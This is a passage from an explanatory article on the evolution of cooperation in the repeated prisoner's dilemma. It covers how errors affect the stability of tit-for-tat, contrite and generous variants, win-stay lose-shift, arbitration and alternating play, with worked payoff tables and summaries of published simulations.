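No nice strategy passes even the test for weak stability under these conditions, because mutants gain by dropping unused punishment states. The cooperative strategies that do pass all open with at least one defection, as Schlag's Tat for Tit does. Always-defect can still invade through variants of these strategies that play the same way but don't punish defection.

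Defection is less secure relative to cooperation than these results suggest, because its invasion barrier applies to only one mutant strategy at a time. Suspicious tit-for-tat has two states and always-defect has one, so among defectors suspicious tit-for-tat earns 1 − 2k a round and always-defect earns 1 − k. When k is tiny, suspicious tit-for-tat is almost neutral, and in a finite population it can still become common enough by chance to give tit-for-tat an advantage. Always-cooperate likewise remains almost neutral among tit-for-tat players, so it can still lead the population away from tit-for-tat.

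Van Veelen and García ran simulations with a cost per state, k, of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0. Average cooperation rose as k fell and appeared to approach the level at k = 0. The formal classification of strategies changes abruptly when k reaches zero, but the behaviour of a finite population does not, because each mutant's chance of taking over changes gradually with k.

How small k must be depends on population size. With k = 0.01, suspicious tit-for-tat earns about one percent less than always-defect among defectors, and it must reach 7.5 percent of the population before tit-for-tat gains. In a population of 100, a suspicious mutant's line reaches that share about one time in eight, compared with one in seven without the cost. In a population of 10,000, the cost lowers its chance from one in 682 to about one in 200,000. In van Veelen and García's simulations with k = 0.01 and w = 0.85, larger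 populations were worse for cooperation, which agrees with this reasoning.

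## How mistakes expose the differences between cooperators

Mistakes break the ties between nice strategies because they trigger instructions that players otherwise never use. Two years after his theorem with Jeffrey Lorberbaum, Robert Boyd worked out what makes a strategy stable when players make mistakes, in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). Plain tit-for-tat fails his condition, but a modified version whose players accept punishment for their own mistakes meets it.

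### How a small chance of error breaks a tie

Suppose each move has probability e of an implementation error, in which a player who means to cooperate defects, or one who means to defect cooperates. Both players see correctly what happened. At e = 0.01, two players get all 20 of their moves right in a ten-round match with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, so almost one such match in five contains a mistake. Longer chains of mistakes are rarer. A cooperative partner defects by accident in both round four and round five in about one of every 10,000 matches that reach round five. But every possible history of moves has some chance of occurring, so every instruction in a strategy has some chance of being used.

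Boyd's condition is that a strategy must be what he called a strong perfect equilibrium against itself. This means that after every possible sequence of moves, including those that only mistakes can produce, a player whose partner follows the strategy must do strictly better by following it too than by doing anything else. The Nash condition is weaker because it compares only total payoffs from the first round on.

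A strategy I that meets Boyd's condition is an ESS. Any different strategy J must make a different move after at least one history. Mistakes sometimes produce that history, and J then earns less against I than strategy I would. J cannot make up the loss elsewhere, because departing from I does not raise its payoff after any other history. Therefore V(I, I) > V(J, I), which satisfies the first part of Maynard Smith's definition, so what mutants earn from each other no longer matters. Because mistakes also alter the payoffs slightly, they must be rare enough not to change which move is best.

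There are infinitely many histories to check, but the economist Robert Sugden found a shortcut in 1986. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes it for any rule that depends on a finite number of situations. In each situation the rule fixes the partner's next move, so a mutant can only cooperate or defect, and each choice leads to a known new situation. Every sequence of choices eventually returns to an earlier situation, so its payoffs can be added up. The rule passes if following it is strictly better than deviating in every situation.

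### Why tit-for-tat fails the test

When two tit-for-tat players meet and one cooperates, its partner may cooperate too or defect by mistake. In both cases the partner is about to copy the player's cooperation, so the player's prospects are the same. But tit-for-tat requires the player to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. The two moves cannot each be the only best reply to the same situation, so tit-for-tat fails Boyd's condition whatever the payoffs and however long the game lasts.

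At w = 0.9, the wrong move is the retaliation. The table shows what a player with a tit-for-tat partner can expect from the round after a single mistake:

| Who made the mistake | TFT player earns | ALLC player earns |
|---|---|---|
| **The partner** | 26.32 | 30 |
| **The player** | 23.68 | 27 |

The top row shows the gain from not retaliating against a defection. After its own mistake, a tit-for-tat player earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, while an unconditional cooperator suffers one round of retaliation and then returns to mutual cooperation.

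The unconditional cooperator gains 3.68 in one role and 3.32 in the other, or 7 in total. A match lasts ten rounds on average, and each player makes a mistake with probability e in each round. Another round follows nine times out of ten, so the expected gain is 9e × 7 = 63e per match, ignoring matches with several mistakes. At e = 0.01 this is 0.63, or about 2 percent of a tit-for-tat player's payoff.

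Tit-for-tat regains an advantage once unconditional cooperators are common. When such a partner slips, a tit-for-tat player takes 5 in the next round and the partner goes on cooperating, so the tit-for-tat player gains 2. That is worth 18e per match. If a is the share of unconditional cooperators, the two effects balance when

63e(1 − a) = 18e·a,

which gives a = 7/9, or 78 percent. Selection pushes always-cooperate up to that share for any small error rate, well past the 4/9 at which a defector profits.

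Mistakes also lower what tit-for-tat players earn from each other. In a game without end, Boerlijst and colleagues put their average at

(R + S + T + P)/4 = 2.25 per round,

instead of 3. The reason is that each player's move is a copy of a copy. A player's move in round 100 goes back to the partner's move in round 99, then to the player's own move in round 98, and so on to the opening cooperation. Every error along this chain reverses the move. After enough rounds, cooperation and defection are equally likely. The other player's moves come from a separate chain with its own errors, so all four outcomes of a round become equally common. A lower error rate delays this result but does not change it.

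Relationships that last ten rounds on average mostly end too early for that. At e = 0.01 and w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players still earn about 29 points each, compared with 30 if neither made mistakes. This loss is a smaller problem for tit-for-tat than the advantage mistakes give its more forgiving rivals.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

Retaliation starts a feud between tit-for-tat players because each treats the other's punishment as a new offence. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a book chapter on the website of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, describes Sugden's remedy, a strategy based on good standing that he called T1 and later writers call contrite tit-for-tat. Both players start in good standing. The rule is to defect if one is in good standing and one's partner is not, and otherwise to cooperate. A player who defects when the rule requires cooperation loses good standing,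 and regains it by cooperating in one later round.

A defection against a partner in bad standing therefore costs the punisher nothing in standing. The next table traces what happens if player A defects by mistake in round three:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrite player A moves** | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| **A's standing after the round** | good | good | bad | good | good | good |
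| **Contrite player B moves** | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| **B's standing after the round** | good | good | good | good | good | good |
| **Plain TFT player A moves** | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Plain TFT player B moves** | C | C | C | D | C | D |

The contrite and plain tit-for-tat players make the same moves through round four. They differ in round five, when a contrite A doesn't retaliate for B's defection.

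A player needs very little information to remember who was at fault, but no fixed number of past moves is enough to work it out. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that if two players have been defecting in turn for a long time, only the player who started is in bad standing. A player who remembers only the last ten rounds cannot tell who that was. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) lists information about standing as a requirement of the contrite strategy and describes a search for an error-correcting rule that does not need it.

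Sugden's method shows that contrite tit-for-tat meets Boyd's condition. A player with a contrite partner can expect these totals by making the move shown and following the rule afterwards:

| Situation | Partner's next move | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both in good standing** | C | 30 | 29.3 |
| **Only the partner in bad standing** | C | 30 | 32 |
| **Only the player in bad standing** | D | 27 | 25.3 |

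If both players have lost their standing, both cooperate next, and the totals are the same as when both are in good standing. In each row, the move that the rule prescribes earns strictly more. A victim who punishes gains 2, earning T = 5 instead of R = 3, because the partner accepts the punishment without retaliating. The player who made the mistake earns 0 by accepting it and then returns to cooperation, for a total of 27. Defecting again earns 1 but only delays the return to cooperation by a round, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3.

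When both players are in good standing, cooperating is best if w > (T − R)/(R − S). Accepting punishment is best if w > (P − S)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs, these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/3. Contrite tit-for-tat therefore needs relationships just as long as Axelrod and Hamilton required for tit-for-tat, except in the borderline case where w is exactly 2/3.

One round of reparation is a convention. The victim loses 3 from the mistake and recovers only 2 from the punishment a round later, worth 1.8. Two rounds would return 3.42, more than the loss. Sugden considered strategies that require two, three or more rounds and thought players would settle on whatever number each expected the other to demand. Reparation must be heavy enough to deter deliberate defection, but light enough that a player in bad standing does better by making amends than by continuing to defect. With the payoffs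 used here, a player can expect 30 × 0.9ʳ from accepting r rounds of punishment and 10 from defecting for the rest of the game, so accepting is worthwhile for up to ten rounds.

According to the FAO chapter, the economist Ken Binmore objected that Sugden's strategy is not strictly stable, since unconditional cooperators and players who demand longer reparation do just as well. He is right if players never make mistakes, in which case contrite tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat are equivalent. But mistakes make these strategies behave differently. For example, a player who demands a second round of reparation from a T1 partner defects on someone who has already regained good standing, and so becomes the offender.

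### How strong the selection is

Unconditional cooperators forgo the 2 points of punishment each time a partner makes a mistake. When they make mistakes themselves, they do what a contrite player does, so they lose nothing there. With 9e expected opportunities to punish in a match, they earn

9e × 2 = 18e

less than contrite players. This is 0.6e as a share of the usual payoff of 30. The disadvantage is the same whether the partner is contrite or cooperates unconditionally, because neither partner retaliates against the punishment. It therefore doesn't shrink as always-cooperate spreads.

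At e = 0.01 the disadvantage is 0.6 percent. Whether so small a difference matters depends on the size of the population. Always-defect earns 14 against a contrite player, the same as against plain tit-for-tat, so unconditional cooperators still have to exceed about 4/9 of the population before a defector profits. The next table gives the chance that a single unconditional cooperator's line gets that far:

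| Error rate | Population of 100 | Population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 in 45 | 1 in 4,445 |
| **0.001** | 1 in 46 | 1 in 22,000 |
| **0.01** | 1 in 52 | about 1 in 70 trillion |

In the population of 100, mistakes in 1% of moves barely slow the drift towards always-cooperate. In the population of 10,000, they stop it, because the same small disadvantage applies over thousands of steps.

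Mutation can still keep the number of unconditional cooperators up. If a fraction μ of births are new mutants of this type, selection and mutation balance in a large population when unconditional cooperators make up a share μ/(0.6e). With μ = 0.001 and a mistake rate of e = 0.01 per move, that share is 17 percent, well below 4/9. With e = 0.001, mutation alone would push it above 4/9. The share stays below 4/9 only if mistakes per move are more than 3.75 times as common as these mutations per birth.

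Contrite players fall into the same alternation with suspicious tit-for-tat as plain tit-for-tat players do, so an unconditional cooperator earns 3.32 more than they do from each suspicious partner. At e = 0.01, this gain outweighs the cooperator's loss of 0.18 from mistakes only if suspicious players exceed 5.4 percent of the population. The mutation rate assumed earlier, one birth in a thousand, kept them at about 0.8 percent, so mistakes would still favour the contrite players. A strict payoff advantage gives some protection against the third strategies in Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof, as long as those strategies stay rare.

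Selection is much weaker against mutants that differ from contrite tit-for-tat only after several mistakes. For example, one lenient variant punishes a partner's first offence but forgives if the partner defects again during the punishment. Between contrite players, that second defection happens only when the same player makes two mistakes in a row. The variant therefore loses only about 16e² per match, which at e = 0.01 is 0.005 percent of its payoff. In a population of 10,000, a loss this small is still within the range of drift.

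This variant introduces a small weakness. An unconditional defector facing it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a total of 31.05, slightly more than the 30 from mutual cooperation. Defectors profit only if the variant has spread to about 94 percent of a population of contrite tit-for-tat players. The descendants of a single mutant reach that share about once in 12,000 attempts, compared with once in 9,400 if the variant were exactly neutral. In a population of a million, they would practically never reach it. A finite population therefore still has an indirect route to defection, even though contrite tit-for-tat is an ESS. Small complexity costs had a similar effect in the simulations by van Veelen and García.

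Boerlijst and colleagues saw such mutants build up in simulations with an error rate of 0.001. Players remembered the last round and both players' standing, and the game never ended. At each step a new strategy appeared with probability 0.01, and strategies grew in proportion to their payoffs. Of 100 runs that started from always-defect with T = 5.5, 11 ended in pure contrite tit-for-tat and 68 in mixtures of its close variants. The other 21 ended in another cooperative strategy based on standing, or in variants of it. With T = 5, as in the worked example, contrite tit-for-tat and its close variants were again the most common outcome.

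Players with this kind of memory have eight instructions, but two contrite players who make a single mistake between them use only five. The other three matter only after at least two mistakes, so variants that differ in those three earn almost the same as the original, which explains the mixtures. Cooperation in the simulations still did not collapse, but the model treated the population as continuous shares with no random births and deaths, so it had less drift than a small population would.

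### Mistakes also protect defectors

Boyd proved that both always-defect and his modified tit-for-tat meet his condition. A player whose partner defects regardless of what happens earns P by defecting and only S by cooperating, so defecting is better after any history. Mistakes therefore make some cooperative strategies stable but do not favor them over defection.

Mistakes also make it harder for a population to escape defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat was a neutral mutant among defectors who never erred. But when a defector cooperates by accident, a suspicious player copies that cooperation in the next round and loses P − S = 1. The average loss is 9e per match, which is a fraction 0.9e of a defector's payoff of 10. In a population of 10,000 with e = 0.01, this lowers the chance that a suspicious mutant's line reaches the 682 copies that tit-for-tat needs from 1 in 682 to about 1 in 52,000.

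That is still much better than always-cooperate's chance among contrite players. Suspicious tit-for-tat has to reach only 7 percent of the population, while always-cooperate has to reach 44 percent. In this example, mistakes make cooperation harder to leave than defection. But the comparison covers only one route out of each, and the lenient variant above shows that there can be an easier route out of cooperation.

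The result for defectors depends on errors in both directions, but some models allow only intended cooperation to fail. Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, justify this by noting that contributing takes an action while defecting means doing nothing. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), which studies players who help others according to their reputations, makes the same assumption and gives lack of resources as an example of why help might fail. If defectors never cooperate by accident, suspicious tit-for-tat again ties with always-defect, so always-defect is no longer strictly stable, though contrite tit-for-tat still is.

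Stability can also come at the expense of cooperation. In Choi and Huhh's game, groups of n players decide whether to contribute to a common good, and each strategy tolerates a certain number of defections before withdrawing. Without mistakes, the strictest strategy is only neutrally stable, like tit-for-tat. With rare mistakes and a high enough chance of another round, the strictest strategy becomes evolutionarily stable. But a single mistake ends cooperation in a group of such players for good, so on average they cooperate for

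1/(1 − (1 − e)ⁿw)

rounds. With five players, w = 0.9 and e = 0.01, this is about 7 rounds instead of 10. The strict players do better than tolerant ones because a tolerant player keeps contributing after the others have stopped. Two tit-for-tat players face the opposite situation, since forgiveness there brings the partner back.

Mistakes also had mixed effects in other models. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (2007) found that mistakes can stabilise some conditional cooperators, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost. Zhang's *Errors can increase cooperation in finite populations* (2018) likewise found that the effect of mistakes depends on the benefit of cooperation. Ioannou's *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (2013) simulated both misplayed and misread moves, and found that more frequent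 mistakes led to simpler strategies, less reciprocal cooperation and less tolerance of defection.

### When players misread each other

Contrition works only if both players agree on who made the mistake. They do after an implementation error, because both see the unintended defection. After a perception error, in which one player misreads the other's move, they don't. Boerlijst and colleagues traced what happens when contrite player A reads B's cooperation in round two as a defection:

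| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A moves** | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **B moves** | C | C | C | D | C | D |

A defects in round three to punish an offence that B never committed. B sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it in round four. A takes this for a second offence. Each believes itself to be in good standing, so neither accepts the other's punishment. They average (T + S)/2 = 2.5 per round until another error interrupts the sequence, as two plain tit-for-tat players do after a misplayed move.

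Always-cooperate then has the same advantage over contrite tit-for-tat that it had over plain tit-for-tat. If each player misreads a move with probability m, an unconditional cooperator gains 63m per match and loses 18e through misplayed moves. Selection favours the contrite players only if

18e > 63m, or e > 3.5m.

At e = 0.01, misreading three moves in a thousand is enough to cancel the advantage of contrite tit-for-tat. Its advantage therefore depends on how often players misread moves compared with how often they make the wrong move by accident.

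Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, note that nobody has measured the rate of perception errors outside the laboratory. They expect it to be high, because people often have incomplete information about what a partner expected and tend to judge their own conduct generously. In their model, a player sometimes defects while believing that it has cooperated. The partner, who saw a defection, asks a third party to arbitrate, and both players accept the ruling. If the arbitrator confirms the defection, the defector loses standing and accepts one round of punishment. If the arbitrator wrongly denies it, the player who complained loses standing instead. In both cases the players agree about who is in bad standing, and they return to cooperation after one round.

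The arbitrator has to be right often enough to make complaining worthwhile. When errors are rare, a justified complaint gains the victim T − R if the arbitrator rules correctly, and costs it R − S if not. With accuracy q, complaining pays if

q(T − R) > (1 − q)(R − S).

With the payoffs used here, this means q > 3/5. In Boyd and Mathew's game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, so the threshold is b/(b + c), or 0.75 when b is three times c. A coin toss would settle the disagreement just as quickly, but players would then do better not to complain, and unconditional cooperators could spread.

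If the arbitrator is accurate enough, following the rule earns strictly more than departing from it at every choice a player faces. This satisfies Boyd's 1989 condition, so neutral mutants that make only small changes to the rule cannot invade. The condition can hold even if half of all intended cooperation fails, provided the arbitrator is right about 90 percent of the time. Boyd and Mathew also tested the rule against the best strategy they could find that remembers only the last round, but they could not rule out invasion by more complex strategies that use arbitration differently.

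Experiments partly support the proposal. In *Third-party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation when perception errors are common* (2024), Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors, in which partners moved one after the other. The players with the highest average payoffs used arbitration and were also forgiving. Contrite players, by contrast, punish whenever their standing entitles them to, and what they gain by punishing is their only advantage over unconditional cooperators.

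## Which cooperative strategies can resist unconditional cooperators under error

Contrite tit-for-tat works only if both players agree on who made a mistake, and its advantage over always-cooperate is small. Other strategies don't need a record of standing. To keep unconditional cooperators out, a strategy must meet two requirements, and tit-for-tat meets neither. Its players must resume cooperating after a mistake, or more forgiving rivals will outscore them. They must also earn more than unconditional cooperators once mistakes occur, or those cooperators can still spread.

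### Strategies that react only to the partner's last move

Tit-for-tat is a reactive strategy, which means it responds only to the partner's previous move. Each reactive strategy has a probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and a probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and always-cooperate has p = q = 1.

The family's weakness is easiest to see in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. The four payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Suppose the partner plays a reactive strategy. Cooperating now costs c, and it raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round from q to p. It has no later effect, because the partner will by then be responding to a newer move. Cooperation therefore returns

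wb(p − q)

for a price of c. The partner's last move appears nowhere in this comparison. If the return exceeds c, a player should cooperate every time, even after being defected on, so an unconditional cooperator earns more than any reactive player who sometimes retaliates. If the return is below c, a player should always defect. If the two are equal, every strategy earns the same. A reactive strategy can therefore never be strictly better than always-cooperate in a population where cooperation pays.

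With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff for the round by 2 when the partner cooperates and by 1 when the partner defects. The partner is more likely to defect after the player's own defection, so cooperating then gives up less on average. If cooperating is the better choice after the player's own cooperation, it is therefore also better after the player's own defection, and always-cooperate is again the best reply.

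### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. If two such players forgive one defection in three, a single mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but too much invites deliberate defection. In 1985 Per Molander calculated the most forgiveness that players can afford in a game without end:

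q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

The first term comes from a player who defects once and then cooperates, gaining T − R and, with probability 1 − q, losing R − S in the next round. The second comes from an unconditional defector, who averages qT + (1 − q)P per round and must not earn more than R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so players can forgive up to one defection in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25 percent for these payoffs, which does not follow from the formula it prints.

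At w = 0.9 the game may end after any round, so the first term becomes 1 − 2/2.7 = 7/27, or about 26 percent. The table shows how much more an unconditional cooperator earns than residents who forgive at that rate or less often. As before, e is the small chance that a player makes the wrong move by accident.

| Residents forgive | Advantage of ALLC per match | As a share of payoff at e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
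| **Never (TFT)** | 63e | 2.1% |
| **10% of defections** | 18e | 0.6% |
| **20% of defections** | 4e | 0.1% |
| **26% of defections** | 0 | 0 |

Generosity removes nearly all of the advantage that mistakes give to always-cooperate. Residents earn more than unconditional cooperators only if they forgive more than 26 percent of defections, and other players can then exploit them. If they forgive one defection in three, for example, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns about 31 from them, more than the 30 from mutual cooperation.

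The limit is even more dangerous in the donation game, because unconditional defectors also earn as much from the residents as the residents earn from each other. They also earn more against defectors than generous players do.

In 1992 simulations described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had samples of reactive strategies compete. They excluded cooperation probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so no player was perfectly consistent. Most runs ended in near-total defection, but the result changed if the sample included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. Defectors still spread at first, but once they had used up the players they could exploit, the few remaining reciprocators recovered and drove them out. The strategy closest to generous tit-for-tat then replaced the one closest to tit-for-tat. After that, new strategies introduced at 1 percent of the population died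 out.

Nowak and Sigmund conjectured that tit-for-tat is needed to start cooperation and generous tit-for-tat to maintain it. Their simulations support this only for reactive strategies, which cannot depend on the player's own last move.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift does take account of it. Repeating a move after T or R and changing it after P or S amounts to cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting if they made different moves. The table traces a mistake by player A in round three, first with a partner who uses the same strategy and then with an unconditional cooperator:

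| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WSLS player A** | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| **WSLS player B** | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| **WSLS player A** | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| **ALLC player B** | C | C | C | C | C | C |

In the first match, A earns T and repeats its defection, while B earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, and both return to cooperation. In the second match, B goes on cooperating, so A earns T every round and keeps defecting. The same happens if the unconditional cooperator makes the mistake, because A earns S, switches to defection and then earns T. The exploitation lasts until one of them makes another mistake.

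Win-stay, lose-shift also recovers when one player misreads the other's move, but contrite tit-for-tat does not. If A takes B's cooperation for a defection, A defects in the next round. The two then play as they would after a misplayed move, with one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes.

These strengths matter only if nobody gains by defecting on purpose. A player who defects once against a win-stay, lose-shift partner and then follows the same strategy earns T, then P, then R in every later round. Cooperating is better if

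R + wR > T + wP, or w > (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, so the probability of another round, w, can never be high enough. At w = 0.9, an unconditional defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on against a win-stay, lose-shift player, for a total of 31.05, while residents each earn 30 against one another.

A lower temptation of T = 4 changes that. The condition becomes w > 1/2, and at w = 0.9 a player can expect these totals:

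| Last round | Partner's next move | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both made the same move** | C | 30 | 29.2 |
| **They made different moves** | D | 25.2 | 28 |

The prescribed move is strictly better in both rows, so win-stay, lose-shift meets Boyd's condition for stability under rare mistakes. (These payoffs describe a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point per round for everyone.)

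Selection against unconditional cooperators is also much stronger among win-stay, lose-shift players than among contrite players. With T = 4 and mistakes in 1 percent of moves, an unconditional cooperator in a win-stay, lose-shift population averages 25.9, which is 12 percent less than the 29.5 the other players average with each other. Among contrite players with the same payoffs, the disadvantage would be about 0.3 percent, because a contrite player gains only from the single round in which it punishes each of its partner's mistakes.

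Win-stay, lose-shift's resistance to unconditional cooperators partly makes up for its vulnerability to unconditional defectors. A defector earns 4 from a win-stay, lose-shift player in every other round, so it gains an advantage once unconditional cooperators make up about 31 percent of the population. In a tit-for-tat population with T = 4, cooperators would have to make up 63 percent. But in a win-stay, lose-shift population of 100, a single unconditional cooperator's line reaches 31 copies only about once in 280 attempts, compared with once in 31 if it were neutral. In a population of 1,000, it practically never reaches 31 percent.

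### Stability results and simulations

The best-known theorem on this subject is in Fudenberg and Maskin's *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (1990). Maskin's *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (2009) explains it with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which are 4, 3, 1 and 0 with one point subtracted from each.

Players in a population might alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. They average 1 per round, half of what full cooperation would give them. If no one makes mistakes, no mutant can do better, because breaking the pattern brings permanent defection. But mistakes sometimes break the pattern, and a mutant can then cooperate once as a signal. If the partner gives the same signal, both cooperate from then on. Otherwise the mutant goes back to defecting. These mutants lose almost nothing when they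 play residents and gain a great deal when they play each other.

The same argument works against any strategy whose players settle for much less than full cooperation, so an evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma must be almost fully cooperative. Maskin adds that win-stay, lose-shift is one such strategy for the payoffs above, whereas mistakes too easily disrupt tit-for-tat. Imhof and colleagues describe the 1990 result as applying to strategies of finite complexity.

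This only seems to contradict Boyd's proof that always-defect is stable under mistakes, since the two results make different assumptions about the future. In Boyd's game, future payoffs have a fixed weight, and a small enough group of signalling mutants always loses because its members give up some payoff to signal in nearly every match and rarely meet each other. The 1990 theorem treats both the chance of a mistake and the discount on future payoffs as infinitesimal. Losing one round's payoff to signal then makes practically no difference, and even a tiny group comes out ahead. The theorem therefore has little bearing on relationships that last ten rounds on average.

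Win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in simulations. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, extended their earlier work to strategies with four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, every run began with players who chose at random, and a few players with a new random strategy entered every 100 generations. After ten million generations, 90 percent of the runs had reached steady mutual cooperation. Strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated 91.7 percent of those cooperative populations, and tit-for-tat or its generous version dominated at most 8.3 percent.

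The winners were close to win-stay, lose-shift but not identical to it, and small differences can matter. In an endless game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an unconditional defector averages exactly 3 against pure win-stay, lose-shift, the same as a cooperator would. If the player almost always, rather than always, returns to cooperation after mutual defection, the defector averages less than 3.

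*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* shows that each strategy's share of a population depends on how much cooperators give up relative to what their partners gain. In a population of 100 with all sixteen deterministic strategies that remember the last round, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common when cooperators gave up relatively little, with 26 percent of the total against 10.9 percent for always-defect. In an example where cooperators gave up more than half of what their partners gained, always-defect had 26.6 percent and win-stay, lose-shift had 7.8 percent. With only the four deterministic reactive strategies available, always-defect had 61.9 percent.

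Imhof and colleagues derived the conditions under which win-stay, lose-shift prevails in very large populations with rare mutations. In an endless donation game, an unconditional defector averages b/2 against a win-stay, lose-shift player, while the residents average b − c with each other, so they can keep defectors out if b > 2c. Replacing established defectors is harder. When selection is weak and tit-for-tat is absent, win-stay, lose-shift does so in the long run only if b > 3c. If tit-for-tat is available, b > 2c is enough, because tit-for-tat invades the defectors first and win-stay, lose-shift then replaces it. Tit-for-tat thus makes cooperation easier to reach but never prevails itself.

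They then added generous tit-for-tat to a simulated population of 10,000 in which cooperation cost 1. At b = 2, players can forgive up to half of all defections under Molander's formula. A generous strategy that forgave half made up only 6 percent of the long-run population, and always-defect made up 89 percent. When the generous strategy forgave one defection in ten instead, it made up 67 percent and always-defect 30 percent. Forgiving much less than the limit protected generous players far better from defectors, though it left more room for unconditional cooperators. At b = 3, win-stay, lose-shift took over almost completely at all three levels of generosity they tried.

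### Tit-for-tat combined with its opposite

Win-stay, lose-shift pays for its success against unconditional cooperators by cooperating with an unconditional defector every other round. Su Do Yi, Seung Ki Baek and Jung-Kyoo Choi looked for a strategy without this weakness in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. They did not wait for one to evolve in a simulation. They set three requirements and searched for strategies that met them all:

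- Two players who use the strategy must cooperate nearly all the time when mistakes are rare.
- A player must earn more than an unconditional cooperator it is paired with, and this advantage must not vanish as mistakes become rarer.
- No partner may be able to exploit the player again and again.

No deterministic strategy that remembers only one round meets all three criteria. Tit-for-tat meets only the third, and win-stay, lose-shift only the first two. Four of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds meet all three. They differ only in how they respond after both players make a mistake at the same time, and Yi, Baek and Choi chose the one that also recovers from such double mistakes.

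A player using this strategy normally plays tit-for-tat. After making a mistake, it switches to anti-tit-for-tat and does the opposite of the partner's last move. It returns to tit-for-tat once both players cooperate again, or if the partner defects twice in a row while the player is cooperating. Two rounds of memory are just enough to notice a mistake, because the player has to compare its last move with the one tit-for-tat required, which was the partner's move in the round before.

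| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A, who errs in round 3** | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| **Partner B, same strategy** | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| **Player A, who errs in round 3** | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| **ALLC partner B** | C | C | C | C | C | C |

In the first match, A defects again in round four because B cooperated in round three. A then cooperates in round five because B retaliated in round four. B, still playing tit-for-tat, defects once more in round five, and then both return to cooperation. From round three to round five, A earns T, P and S, and B earns S, P and T, so their totals are equal apart from a small difference due to discounting. An unconditional cooperator does not retaliate, so A keeps defecting against it.

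A partner cannot trigger this exploitation deliberately, because it starts only when A departs from its own rule. If the partner errs, A retaliates once and both return to cooperation. The strategy can therefore exploit unconditional cooperators without becoming easy to exploit itself.

Yi, Baek and Choi also tested the new strategy in an infinite population against the sixteen deterministic strategies that remember one round. Players made mistakes in 1 percent of moves, and mutation kept every strategy present. The new strategy took over nearly the whole population from 99.3 percent of 4,854 starting mixtures. Cooperation gave the partner exactly twice what it cost, which favoured the new strategy because win-stay, lose-shift is only just an equilibrium at that ratio in an endless game. The test also left out the other strategies that remember two rounds, so it cannot show whether close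 variants would drift in.

The strategy also needs very long relationships. If a player misreads the partner, cooperation may not return until another mistake restores it, which takes about 1/e rounds. At e = 0.01 that is roughly a hundred rounds, ten times the average length of a match at w = 0.9.

### When players take turns

People who do each other favours usually take turns, and so do vampire bats that share blood. Win-stay, lose-shift fails to repair mistakes when players take turns, because they no longer look back at the same round. Suppose that two cooperating players each cooperate if the last two moves, their own and the partner's, were the same, and defect otherwise. One of them defects by mistake. The sequence of moves from then on, with the players alternating, is

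D, D, C, D, D, C, D, D, C …

Only one move in three is cooperative, and the sequence goes on until another mistake interrupts it.

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, worked out which strategies can sustain cooperation when players take turns. They considered an infinitely repeated donation game and strategies that respond to each player's last move. Against such a strategy, a player can do as well by responding only to the partner's last move as by also remembering its own. To check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, it is therefore enough to test it against four mutants: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat.

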